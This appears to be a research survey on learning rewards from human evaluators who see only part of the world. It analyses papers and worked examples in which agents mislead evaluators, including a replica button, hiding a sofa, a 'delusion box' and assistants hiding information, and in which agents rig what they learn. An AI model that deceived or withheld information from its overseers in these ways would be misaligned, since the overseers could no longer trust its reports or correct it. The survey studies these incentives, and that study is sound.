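The simplest approach is to choose tasks in which the evaluator lacks information but not skill, and give the model only what the evaluator saw. This is close to ordinary RLHF, except that in ordinary RLHF the reward model would be given the full course of events during training. But the same observations can lead to different beliefs. A suspicious owner and a model with more trusting assumptions could draw different conclusions about the sofa from the same bare floor.

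For tasks that also exceed the evaluator's skill, one could prompt or fine-tune the model to think like a human evaluator. But a model can imitate a person's answers without imitating their beliefs internally. Lang and Forré cite studies in which researchers could sometimes read the truth of a statement from a model's activations even when its output was false. By contrast, they also cite a model that Binz and colleagues trained to predict human behaviour, whose activations also helped predict people's brain activity in the same task. Finally, one could use a version of the model from partway through its training, in the hope that it has the same blind spots as the evaluator.

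The ratings must also be varied enough for the model to be complete. In an example from Lang and Forré, an evaluator rates code samples but misses a security flaw in one. If no other sample has a flaw that the evaluator notices, the ratings contain no information about how bad flaws are, so a return function that rewards flaws would fit the ratings. Adding one sample with a flaw that the evaluator notices solves the problem, even if they still miss the other flaw. The evaluator must sometimes recognise each kind of problem that could occur, but doesn't have to catch every flaw.

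Comparisons cause a further difficulty because they determine ratings only up to an added constant. When the learner applies the weights to full courses of events, that constant may become an amount that differs from one course of events to another. The amount is the same for all of them if the strengths of the features always add up to the same total, as with probabilities that add up to 1, but the activations of a foundation model usually don't have a fixed total.

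Lang and Forré report no experiments. The studies they cite support parts of the proposal, such as linear features, but don't show that any model's activations match an evaluator's mistaken beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest starting with synthetic evaluators whose features and beliefs are known, and comparing the method with ordinary RLHF as the evaluator sees less.

### Errors in the learner's own beliefs

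*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) analyses a learner that can't see the state either. The learner estimates how the world changes and what each state looks like, then uses these estimates to update its beliefs about the state by Bayes' rule. It infers reward weights from comparisons, using its beliefs in place of the true states. Because the estimates are slightly wrong, every update adds an error.

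They prove that the expected error in the learner's beliefs after *t* steps is at most

*c* × (1 − α^*t*) / (1 − α),

where *c* is proportional to the errors in the estimated model and α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) must be less than 1. To find κ_P, take any two states and the same action, and measure how much the probabilities for the next state overlap. The smallest such overlap is κ_P, and κ_Φ is the smallest overlap between the observations that two states produce. If κ_P = 0.8 and κ_Φ = 0.6, then α = 0.44, and the error never exceeds about 1.8*c*, however long the history.

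The cleaning robot doesn't meet this condition. Dust stays where it is, whether in the bin or under the sofa, so κ_P is 0 and α is at least 1. An early mistake about where the dust went may persist indefinitely. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition can be too strict for nearly deterministic worlds.

Their main theorem bounds the error in the inferred reward weights. It assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that evaluators follow the choice formula introduced earlier, with β = 1. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the bound is

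√*d* / (*k*√*N*) + *TR*(1 + *TRM*/2)ε / (*k*√ζ) + *M*√ζ.

Here *d* is the number of weights, *N* the number of comparisons, *T* the length of each history and ε the average error in the learner's beliefs. *R* and *M* are limits on the sizes of the features and the weights, and ζ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. More comparisons shrink only the part that contains *N*. With Zolnouri and Cayci's choice of ζ, the rest shrinks roughly in proportion to √ε when ε is small, so halving it requires reducing ε to about a quarter of its value.

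The bound grows very quickly with history length, because *k* = 1/(2 + e^(2*TRM*) + e^(−2*TRM*)). Even with *R* = *M* = 1 and histories of five steps, 1/*k* is about 22,000. Zolnouri and Cayci report that synthetic experiments follow the predicted pattern, but the formula would be a poor guide to how many comparisons a real system needs.

Zolnouri and Cayci assume that the evaluator's choices reflect the exact posterior under the true model of the world, so in their analysis only the learner has mistaken beliefs. The learner's errors about the world are therefore also errors about what the evaluator believes.

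Suppose that there is dust under the sofa in only one in 20 pictures of a plain bare floor, but a "clean" owner believes it is one in five. When the cover is crumpled, the owner correctly believes that the dust is in the bin with probability 0.25. The owner therefore values the two pictures at 0.8 and 0.25, a difference of 0.55. A robot with a perfect model of the world has ε = 0, but it assumes that the owner assigns probabilities of 0.95 and 0.25 to the dust being in the bin. It therefore infers that the bin is 0.55 / 0.7 ≈ 0.79 better than the sofa, when the true difference is 1, and more comparisons won't correct this error.

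## Would the agent mislead the evaluator?

An agent that can predict the evaluator's beliefs can also predict which of its actions would make them false. A face-value learner values whatever looks good to the evaluator, so it sometimes gains from such actions, as in deceptive inflation. *Not Deceiving the Evaluator* conjectures that an agent that treats rewards as evidence does not try to deceive the evaluator.

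The conjecture has two premises. One is that the agent's utility depends on the true state and not on the reward, so the agent gains nothing when the evaluator approves of something that didn't happen. The other is that when the evaluator learns more about the state from observations, the agent learns more about the utility function from the rewards. The agent therefore has a reason to reduce the evaluator's uncertainty about the state.

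The post doesn't define deception, and a commenter asked how anyone could claim that a design avoids something they can't define. The author replied that the agent is built without using the concept, so a bad definition can't change what the agent does, although it can ruin an argument about the agent's behavior. A narrow definition is enough here. The agent misleads the evaluator if it chooses an action because the action will make the evaluator more confident of something false.

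Another commenter asked how the agent could deceive an evaluator who sees everything it sees. It can if the two have different priors, because they may then draw different conclusions from the same record. For example, the evaluator might think it very unlikely that the observations come from a "delusion box", a device that manufactures all of them. An agent that knew how to build one could exploit that belief.

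### Turning down a higher reward

In the comments on the post, its author gives an example in which the agent could mislead the evaluator but doesn't. The agent is almost certain of the evaluator's utility function and almost certain that it starts in state A.

| State | What the agent and evaluator see | Utility per step |
|---|---|---|
| A, A′ or A″ | A | 0 |
| B | B | −1 |
| C | C | 10 |
| BC | C | −1 |
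| D | D | 0 |

The agent also knows that the evaluator assigns a probability of 1/9 to A and 8/9 to A″. The actions are "attempt", "delude", "stay" and "go". In A, "delude" takes the agent to A′, and "attempt" from A′ leads to BC, which looks like C but is as bad as B. In A″, "delude" does nothing.

We can calculate how often an ordinary attempt succeeds from the evaluator's beliefs. After the agent deludes, attempts and arrives somewhere that looks like C, the evaluator gives C a probability of 4/5 and BC a probability of 1/5. Let *p* be the probability that an attempt from A″ leads to C. If an attempt from A′ always leads to BC, the evaluator's odds for C over BC are (8/9 × *p*) to 1/9, or 8*p* to 1. These odds must be 4 to 1, so *p* = 1/2. The other half of the attempts presumably lead to B, from which "go" leads to D. Since A differs from A″ only in what "delude" does, an attempt from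 A should have the same probabilities.

The agent's best policy is to attempt straight away, stay if it reaches C and go to D if it doesn't. Over ten steps, this has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1) = 49.5. The evaluator's beliefs about C and B are accurate in this case, so the expected rewards add up to 49.5 as well. (These totals count only what each new state contributes. Strictly, the evaluator in the post enters the value of the whole sequence so far.)

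If the agent deludes first, it spends nine of the ten steps in BC. The expected reward is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7.8 per step, or 70.2 in total, but the true utility is −1 per step, or −9 in total. A reward maximiser with the same beliefs would delude, but the agent in the post makes an honest attempt.

This supports the first premise well but hardly tests the second, because the agent already knows what the evaluator wants and can learn almost nothing from the rewards. The author adds that the agent doesn't need to be so certain. The same reasoning applies whenever a state looks good, is bad under many candidate utility functions, and seems unlikely to the evaluator. But an agent that is unsure of the utility function also values rewards as information, and it might mislead the evaluator to get better information.

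### A false belief that makes the rewards more useful

The author expected the value of information to favour honesty. If the evaluator thinks they are in another region of the state space, their rewards will be about that region and may be less relevant to the states the agent can choose between. The lookalike state had this effect in the earlier example with eleven numbered states, lowering the agent's expected utility from 5 to 4.

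The evaluator can also have a false belief about the state the agent needs to learn about. In a counterexample that isn't in the post, an agent must choose permanently between two places, X and Y. One is worth 1 and the other 0, and the agent thinks each is equally likely to be the good one. Before choosing, it can press a button that takes it to a harmless replica of X. The replica is worth 0 whichever place is good. The agent knows it's a replica, but the evaluator is 90% sure it's X.

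If X is the good place, the evaluator's sampled reward at the replica is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. If Y is the good place, the reward is always 0.

| Reward at the replica | Probability | Agent's posterior that X is good | Agent's choice | Probability that the choice is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 1 | X | 1 |
| 0 | 0.55 | 1/11 | Y | 10/11 |

Pressing the button therefore has an expected utility of 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 10/11 = 0.95, compared with 0.5 for choosing at once. If the evaluator knew the place was a replica, the reward would be 0 in either case and the agent would learn nothing, so pressing would also have an expected utility of 0.5.

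Now suppose a second button leads to the same replica but also displays a sign that truthfully states where the agent is. The evaluator trusts the sign. The agent prefers the button without the sign, and would give up as much as 0.45 to avoid the other one. Its only reason is that the sign would correct the evaluator's false belief, so choosing the button without the sign misleads the evaluator even in the narrow sense.

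More generally, if the evaluator gives probability *q* to being in X, pressing is worth 0.5 + 0.5*q*, because the agent chooses correctly whenever Y is good and in a fraction *q* of the cases where X is good. The more mistaken the evaluator is, the better the agent does, and if the evaluator is certain of the falsehood, the agent always chooses correctly. Such an evaluator has no uncertainty about the state, so an interest in reducing the evaluator's uncertainty isn't the same as an interest in telling them the truth.

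The second premise fails because rewards carry information about the states the evaluator thinks they might be in, but the agent wants information about the states it will choose between. Informing the evaluator helps the agent when these states are the same. If the agent could visit the real X for a moment before deciding, and the evaluator thought there was a 10% chance it was a replica, the agent would convince the evaluator it was real, since this would raise the agent's expected utility from 0.95 to 1. The agent wants the evaluator to believe they are in X whether or not they are.

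The cleaning robot could face a choice like this if it were unsure whether to throw away an old sofa. It could hide the sofa in the garage for an evening, let the owner believe it was gone for good, and see what reward the owner entered. If the owner was upset, the robot would bring the sofa back.

The owner might also mind being tricked. The utility function in the post covers whole sequences of states, so it can include that dislike, and an agent that knew about it would take it into account. In the replica example, the agent would still press the button if being misled lowered the evaluator's utility by less than 0.45.

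The counterexample still works when the agent considers every computable world, prior and utility function, as the agent in the post does, and not just two places and a replica. The post requires only that each combination has some initial probability, so the designers could give 99% to the combinations in the counterexample and spread the remaining 1% over all the others. If all utilities are between 0 and 1, pressing is then worth at least 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94, and any policy that doesn't press is worth at most 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 ≈ 0.51. The example with states A to D relies on the same kind of near-certainty. The conjecture is therefore false as a claim about all such agents, though it could hold for some choices of prior.

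The trick also has limited use. If the evaluator knows that nobody can leave X, they will realise they were in a replica as soon as the agent goes to Y, and pressing the same button again would then reveal nothing. The agent needs a new misconception for each thing it wants to learn this way, although one may be enough for an irreversible choice.

### When an assistant hides things to help

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that works much like the replica. In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant act in the same world and share a reward function, but only the person knows what it is, so the assistant has to infer it from what the person does. In the paper's games, the person and the assistant may each see only part of the state.

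In the example, a person chooses between two computers in a cluster to run a job. Each computer specialises in either GPUs or CPUs, and the CPUs are made by AMD or Intel. The person cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about the manufacturer, but the assistant knows neither preference. Both available computers specialise in CPUs. The assistant can make one of them look like a GPU machine, watch which one the person picks, and use what it learns when it later schedules a job for the person.

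Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right kind of machine gives the person 1 more unit of utility than the wrong kind on each later job, and that getting the less preferred manufacturer loses them 0.1. Starting from even odds, the assistant gains an average of 0.5 on each later job by learning the preference, while the false display loses the person at most 0.1 now. As with the replica, a false belief about the present reveals a preference that matters later. But this assistant creates the false belief by altering the display, whereas the agent at the replica exploits a mistake the evaluator already makes.

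Emmons and colleagues say an action interferes with observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would have given the person a more informative observation. Their definition doesn't involve false beliefs. One observation is more informative than another if somebody could produce the second from the first without knowing the state, perhaps by adding random noise, but couldn't do the reverse. For example, covering the sign at the replica turns the view with the sign into the view without it, but nobody could work out what the sign says from the second view. Pressing the button without the sign is therefore an interfering action.

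Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs, meaning that things they consider 90% likely happen 90% of the time. Interference makes such a person less certain but not systematically wrong. The evaluator at the replica starts with a wrong prior, so their beliefs may not be calibrated.

An assistant may hide things not only to learn a person's preferences but also to pass on what it knows. Suppose a person wants to install CUDA and can see which of ten versions are available, but only the assistant knows which of those are compatible with the other software. The assistant can't send messages, but it can remove versions from the list. If four versions are available and one is compatible, a person who picks at random from the full list succeeds a quarter of the time, but always succeeds if the assistant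 removes the three incompatible ones. In this game, the assistant takes interfering actions in every optimal pair of policies.

This incentive disappears if the assistant can tell the person which version to install. Emmons and colleagues prove that, with an unlimited communication channel from the assistant to the person, some optimal pair of policies contains no interfering actions. They warn that people need time to read real messages and may misunderstand them.

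An optimal pair without interfering actions also exists if the assistant sees nothing that the person doesn't. In one example, an assistant tries to install CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and succeeds half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't, or do nothing, which is worth 0. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the person does nothing. With a log, the person runs it only when the installation has worked, for an expected value of 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, which exposes its failures, whereas the face-value learner that Lang and colleagues studied hid its errors.

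The remaining incentive comes from human error. Emmons and colleagues model error with the choice formula introduced earlier. In one example, a person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show a full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which identifies only the better setting.

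With β = 1, a person who reads the manual picks the better setting 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7. Their expected utility is 0.5 × 0.73 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.999 × 7 ≈ 3.86. A person who reads the summary knows only that the better setting is worth 4 on average, and picks it 98% of the time. Their expected utility is about 3.93, so the assistant does slightly better by withholding the exact values.

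This effect comes entirely from the assumption that people choose carelessly when they know that little is at stake. If people made mistakes at the same rate whatever the stakes, the two pages would be equally good. Emmons and colleagues attribute the effect to the manual being more complicated and so easier to misread, but nothing in the formula represents complexity.

### Interference by a whole policy

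A person who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions of CUDA learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore add a definition that compares policies instead of single actions. A policy interferes if, at some step, the assistant could have chosen its actions in a way that had the same effects on the world but gave a person who knew the policy more information about the state. By this standard, removing the incompatible versions isn't interference.

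They prove that every assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere. The proof starts with any optimal pair and replaces an interfering policy with a more informative one. The person can then mentally blur the extra information exactly as the assistant would have, and act as before. The new pair does as well as the old one, so it is also optimal. This extends a standard result about a single decision-maker, for whom free information never makes the best achievable outcome worse.

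But the theorem doesn't show that a real person would play their part in that pair. In the cluster example, the assistant can show the two CPU machines as they are if the person picks the first machine to signal a preference for GPUs and the second to signal a preference for CPUs. The person would have to agree on this code in advance and ignore which manufacturer they like, which Emmons and colleagues consider implausible. They prove that in some games, if the person picks what they like best at the moment, an optimal assistant has to interfere under both definitions.

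The evaluator in *Not Deceiving the Evaluator* behaves like the second kind of person, entering the utility of a state drawn from their beliefs even when another entry would be more useful to the agent. At the replica, a cooperative evaluator who read the sign could enter 1 anyway to show that X is the good place, and the agent would then have no reason to hide the sign. But the agent doesn't expect this, so the theorem gives the agent no reason to be open.

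Emmons and colleagues show that interference is unnecessary when the agent and the person can send each other messages, even if the person just picks what they like. This suggests a remedy for the replica. If the agent could ask which place was better and get a truthful answer, its expected utility would be 1, compared with 0.95 from pressing the button. An agent with an easy and reliable way to ask has no reason to stage anything. The agent in the post has no such option, because it believes the evaluator responds only to what they think has actually happened.

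### How much an assistant should hide

Interference also destroys information, and Emmons and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulated game. A person chooses one of five products. Each product's utility is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person sees the first number for every product, and the assistant sees the second number for some. The assistant can hide a fixed number of products, from none to four, and the person then chooses among the rest using the formula for error-prone choice. The assistant does best by hiding the products with the lowest second numbers, counting any second number it can't see as 0.5.

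The simulations ran 30,000 trials for each setting. When the assistant saw two of the second numbers and the person chose almost at random, it did best by hiding four products, which in effect made the choice for the person. As the person became more reliable, hiding many products did more harm to the results. An assistant that saw none of the second numbers did worse if it hid anything. The best number of products to hide increased as the assistant saw more of the second numbers, but only up to a point.

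The same pattern appears in a case simple enough to calculate exactly, where the person always picks the visible product that is best according to the number they can see.

| Products hidden | Expected utility if the assistant sees no second numbers | Expected utility if it sees all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

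For example, if the assistant sees all five numbers and hides the two products with the lowest, the other three average 2/3. The person then picks the one of those three with the highest number on their own scale. That number averages 3/4, so the total averages about 1.42.

The simulated person never wondered why products were missing, and the assistant had no way to explain. These assumptions make hiding products more attractive than it would be with someone who could ask. The assistant also already knows what the person wants, so the experiment leaves out the incentive most relevant to the replica. Emmons and colleagues leave to future work both tests with human subjects and games in which the assistant has to learn preferences.

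### Misleading the evaluator is not rigging the result

An agent that can choose what the evaluator believes may not be able to choose what it learns about the evaluator's utility function. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, defines two properties that help to separate these abilities. The paper is about agents that learn a reward function, which plays the role of a utility function here, while pursuing it. A learning process is any rule that gives each reward function a probability at the end of a complete history.

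The process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the reward function it expects to end up with on average. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on the environment, so that the agent can find out about it but can't affect it. In symbols, there has to be a fixed rule P(*R* | μ) that gives the probability of each reward function *R* in each environment μ, such that

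P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | μ) × P(μ | *h*)

for every complete history *h*, where the sum runs over the environments. An uninfluenceable process is never riggable, but a process that isn't riggable can still be influenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Succeeding as a banker is worth 10 and as a doctor 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact.

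If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is influenceable but not riggable. The child has even odds of becoming a banker whichever parent they ask, but when the parents disagree, the choice of parent still decides the career. In a chess example of how this can go wrong, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal so that it will want its own side to lose. White and black are still equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent reverses the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

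Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a small grid world. The agent could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each turn reduced its reward by 0.1. The father was one square away and the mother was two. The standard agent gave the two careers equal weight until it asked a parent. The researchers compared it with an agent whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked, and treated that as the correct goal for both agents.

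| What the parents will say | Standard agent's behaviour | Its true reward | Other agent's behaviour | Its true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (known) | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (known) | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| Each answer a coin toss | Asks the father and obeys | 2.45 | Asks the mother and obeys | 5.0 |

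In the first row, the standard agent asks a question whose answer it already knows, because its goal changes only when it hears the answer. In the second row, it avoids asking for the same reason. While it is undecided, it values the money at 5, half of 10, and asking would leave it with only the stethoscope, worth 1. In the third row, it asks the father because he is closer, although only the mother's answer counts.

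The agent in *Not Deceiving the Evaluator* avoids all of these faults. It treats what the evaluator wants as a fixed fact about the world and updates its probabilities only by Bayes' rule. Its learning process is therefore uninfluenceable, which implies that it is also unriggable.

This remains true when the agent misleads the evaluator. At the replica, the agent assigns probability 0.45 to a reward of 1, which would raise its posterior for "X is good" to 1, and probability 0.55 to a reward of 0, which would lower it to 1/11. The average posterior is 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 1/11 = 0.5, which equals the prior. With the sign on display, the posterior would be 0.5 every time. The agent misleads the evaluator only because the evaluator's false belief makes the reward more informative.

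Rigging doesn't require a false belief either. The child who asks the mother because she will say "banker" hasn't misled anybody. So a method that prevents rigging can leave the motive to mislead in place. Armstrong and colleagues propose such a method, which can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers fix a default policy and define the agent's goal as whatever it would have learned by following that policy. In one of the paper's examples, the agent maximises the reward function that somebody would have written down and put in an envelope if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent could forge the letter, but it wouldn't learn from the forgery what that person would have written. The method would change nothing for the agent at the replica, because that agent's actions already can't alter the evaluator's utility function.

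The guarantee that the expected posterior equals the prior holds only under the agent's own model of the evaluator. Suppose the agent initially assigns probability 0.6 to X being good and still believes that the replica will fool the evaluator, but the evaluator has since learned about it. The agent expects pressing the button to raise its expected utility from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.94. In fact, the evaluator always enters 0. The agent takes this as evidence against X, lowers its probability from 0.6 to about 0.13, and goes to Y every time. It is then right 40% of the time, compared with 60% if it had not pressed the button.

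## Do evaluators report their utilities honestly?

The agent in *Not Deceiving the Evaluator* treats each reward as the true utility of something the evaluator thinks may have happened. A reader pointed out in the post's comments that the evaluator might do better by giving a reward other than the true utility. The agent plans with its own beliefs about the world, so even if it knows exactly what the evaluator wants, it may choose a plan that the evaluator expects to turn out badly. The evaluator can change that plan only through the rewards.

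### A disagreement about a bridge

Here is an example that isn't from the post. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Crossing is worth 10 to the evaluator if the bridge is safe and −10 if it collapses, and staying is worth 0. The evaluator thinks the bridge is safe with probability 0.9, while the agent thinks the probability is only 0.2. They have seen the same evidence and disagree only because their priors differ. Before deciding, the agent simulates a safe crossing and a collapse, and the evaluator enters a reward for each.

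| Reward for a safe crossing | Reward for a fall | Agent's expected utility of crossing | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | −6 | Stay |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | Cross |
| 45 | −1.25 | 8 | Cross |

In the first row, the rewards are honest and the agent stays, although the evaluator values crossing at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. In the second row, the evaluator pretends that a fall does no harm, and the agent crosses. Any reward above −2.5 for the fall would also make the agent cross.

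In the third row, the evaluator multiplies each true utility by the ratio of their own probability to the agent's, so 10 becomes 10 × 0.9/0.2 = 45 and −10 becomes −10 × 0.1/0.8 = −1.25. The agent now values crossing at 8, just as the evaluator does. It would pay a toll worth 5 to cross, as the evaluator would want, but would refuse after the rewards in the second row. This works because the agent's choice depends only on the product of probability and utility.

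The post's author agreed that the evaluator has this incentive but thought human evaluators would be wise to report honestly, rather than assume they know something the AI doesn't. If the bridge is safe with probability *p*, crossing is worth 20*p* − 10 on average, so the lie helps only if *p* is above one half. So the advice is good for an evaluator who trusts the agent's judgment more than their own. But it gives an evaluator who is confident in the 0.9 no reason to be honest, and nothing in the post guarantees that the agent's prior is better.

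Even a confident evaluator may have other reasons to be honest, one being that the agent will keep using what it has learned. Suppose the agent later reaches a second bridge, which both think has only a 0.1 probability of being safe. An agent that has learned that falls are harmless values crossing at 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 and crosses, although the evaluator values this at −8.

The lie also removes the agent's reason to check the bridge. Suppose an inspection would show for certain whether the bridge is safe. After honest rewards, the agent values inspecting at 0.2 × 10 = 2, since it would then cross only if the bridge were safe, so it inspects if this costs less than 2. If the evaluator enters 0 for a fall, the agent considers falling no worse than staying, so it crosses without inspecting. By the evaluator's beliefs, the lie is worth 8 and honesty is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 minus the cost of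 the inspection. Honesty is therefore better whenever an inspection costs less than 1.

### Can both policies be optimal at once?

The author also doubted that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning always has a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of policies, one for the agent and one for the evaluator, each of which is best given the other. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others introduced this model in 2016. It is an assistance game in which the person and the robot both see the whole state.

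If the two also share a prior and the game is finite, an equilibrium is easy to find. There are finitely many pairs of deterministic policies, so some pair has the highest expected utility. That pair is an equilibrium because neither player can raise the expected utility by switching to another policy.

With different priors, this argument fails. The players may disagree about which pair has the highest expected utility, even though they share a utility function, so each might want to move away from the other's favourite. But John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has an equilibrium if the players can choose their strategies at random. The theorem still applies when the players' expected payoffs differ because of their beliefs, so the doubt about whether an equilibrium exists is mistaken for finite games. The post's setting has infinitely many states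 and possible utility functions, so Nash's theorem doesn't guarantee an equilibrium there.

Even in equilibrium, the agent may not learn what the evaluator wants. Suppose the agent thinks the evaluator is equally likely to be careful, valuing a fall at −10, or bold, valuing it at 0. Either evaluator thinks the bridge is safe with probability 0.9 and wants the agent to cross. If one reward for the fall made the agent more likely to cross than another, both evaluators would enter it, and the agent couldn't tell which evaluator it had. It would then average the value of crossing for the careful evaluator (−6) and the bold one (2), get 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 2 = −2, and stay. In equilibrium, the agent therefore stays whatever reward the evaluator enters.

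This is a real loss for the bold evaluator, because the agent would also want to cross if it knew how little that evaluator minds falling. If the evaluators shared the agent's belief of 0.2, neither would gain by imitating the other, because the careful one would want the agent to stay and the bold one would want it to cross.

When the evaluator and the agent share beliefs, the evaluator has no motive to mislead the agent, but in their best pair of policies, rewards may still not be literal utilities. They could do as well or better with a code in which, for example, a reward of 1 means "keep going this way". An agent that expects rewards to be utilities would misread this code.

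### Praise as an instruction

Experiments suggest that people use something like this code without any prior agreement. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked whether people give rewards for a learner to maximise or to tell it which actions are right. In their task, a virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. It has to walk up two tiles and then right two tiles to reach a house, without entering the garden that covers the other four.

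Either kind of reward could teach this route, but the two lead to different results if the dog can walk in a loop. Suppose the owner praises every step towards the house and ignores steps back. A dog that takes praise as a sign of the right action learns the route, while one that maximises praise learns to walk back and forth. Ho and colleagues call a loop that earns more reward than punishment a positive reward cycle. An owner who expected the dog to maximise rewards would avoid creating one.

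In the first experiment, 39 people each watched 24 different dogs take a single step and chose a response on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to 1 (a few treats), with scolding at −0.5 and praise at 0.5. Participants also said which sequences of rewards and punishments a dog would prefer to nothing. By these answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would want to repeat. One six-step loop, along the path and back through the garden, earned an average total of 1.20.

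The rewards around the loop totaled 1.20, so they weren't just a reshaped version of "only the house matters", even if the participants were only praising progress. Rewards that come only from potential shaping cancel around a loop, apart from discounting.

The responses of 15 people followed the pattern "praise right steps, punish wrong ones", while another 16 people mostly rewarded the dog for being on the path, even if it was walking away from the house. The second group came closer to rating states, but a dog that maximised their rewards would also have had little reason to go indoors.

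People might stop rewarding each step once the dog had learned the route, which would remove the loop. In two further experiments, the dog improved over several days regardless of what participants did. After two perfect days, the six-step loop still earned an average of 0.67. After seven perfect days, the average was 0.19, no longer clearly different from zero, but people still gave rewards of about 0.4 for correct steps along the way.

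The last three experiments tested whether people would change their approach if it failed. In each one, 180 people taught one of six learning programs for ten simulated days. Four maximised the rewards, and two used them to infer which behaviour the teacher wanted. People taught all six to stay on the path, but were much more successful at getting the two inferring programs into the house. The reward maximisers often walked back and forth to collect more praise, and people didn't respond by giving them smaller rewards for steps along the way. The results were similar when the learner appeared as a child instead of a dog. Simulated teachers that mainly rewarded reaching the house, and punished steps into the garden or backwards, could teach every program, so the task wasn't too hard.

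An agent that expects honest utilities could misread this kind of praise in two ways, depending on what it thinks each reward refers to. Suppose the owner gives 0.5 for every step towards the house, including the last, and 0 for every step back. The day ends when the dog goes in or after ten steps. If the agent treats each reward as the value added by that step alone, going straight in takes four steps and is worth 4 × 0.5 = 2. Taking three steps back along the way requires three more steps forward, which raises the total to 7 × 0.5 = 3.5, so the agent goes back and forth before going in.

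The agent in the post takes each reward as the utility of the whole sequence so far and cares only about the utility at the end, so it has no reason to collect praise. But it would consider a day that ended with any step towards the house as good as one that ended in the house, because the owner entered 0.5 for both. (This assumes that the agent's prior lets it generalise from past sequences to similar new ones.)

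The size of a reward may also be poor evidence of utility. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to work as well as a harmful one. An evaluator who expects this could give only −1 for a serious mistake, because a small sign of disapproval seems enough. An agent that took the number literally would conclude that the mistake hardly mattered.

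### Praise for doing better than usual

A reward can also depend on the agent's earlier behavior. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, had people train a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without walking through green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but unnecessarily long route. The table shows how people rated the first step of that round on a scale from −50 to 50.

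| What the dog had done before | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Walked through the green cells | 9.8 | 24 |
| Taken the long, safe route | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Taken the shortest safe route | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad and to punish the same step otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues model this with the advantage function,

A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*).

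Q is the expected return if the learner takes action *a* in state *s* and then behaves as usual, and V is the expected return if it behaves as usual from *s* onward. The advantage is therefore positive if the action is better than the learner's usual behavior and negative if it is worse.

The data only partly support this model. It correctly predicts that people praise a bad dog for a mediocre step. But when a dog repeats its usual behaviour, the advantage is 0, so the model predicts a reward of 0, and people gave −18.3 on average. They gave that dog lower rewards than the good dog that had got worse, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. MacGlashan and colleagues also don't report how many people took part. The experiments by Ho and colleagues fit the model only roughly too, since people gave smaller rewards as the dog improved but still rewarded it after a week without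 mistakes.

Learning programs that don't account for this habit can forget what they have learned. TAMER, an earlier system by W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, learns to predict the trainer's feedback for each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. It assumes that the feedback doesn't depend on how the learner currently behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, with many rewards in quick succession, and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When the robot saw both, it correctly stayed still. The trainer then rewarded it once for staying. Because this reward was smaller than the earlier bursts, it lowered the predicted feedback for staying, and the robot moved forward.

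Their own system, COACH, uses each reward to adjust its behaviour directly, so any positive reward makes the action more likely. It learned five behaviours on the same robot, each in under two minutes, though the only trainer was one of the researchers. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that if the feedback exactly equals the advantage, a related method, E-COACH, converges, which means that the learner settles on a stable behaviour, though not necessarily the best one.

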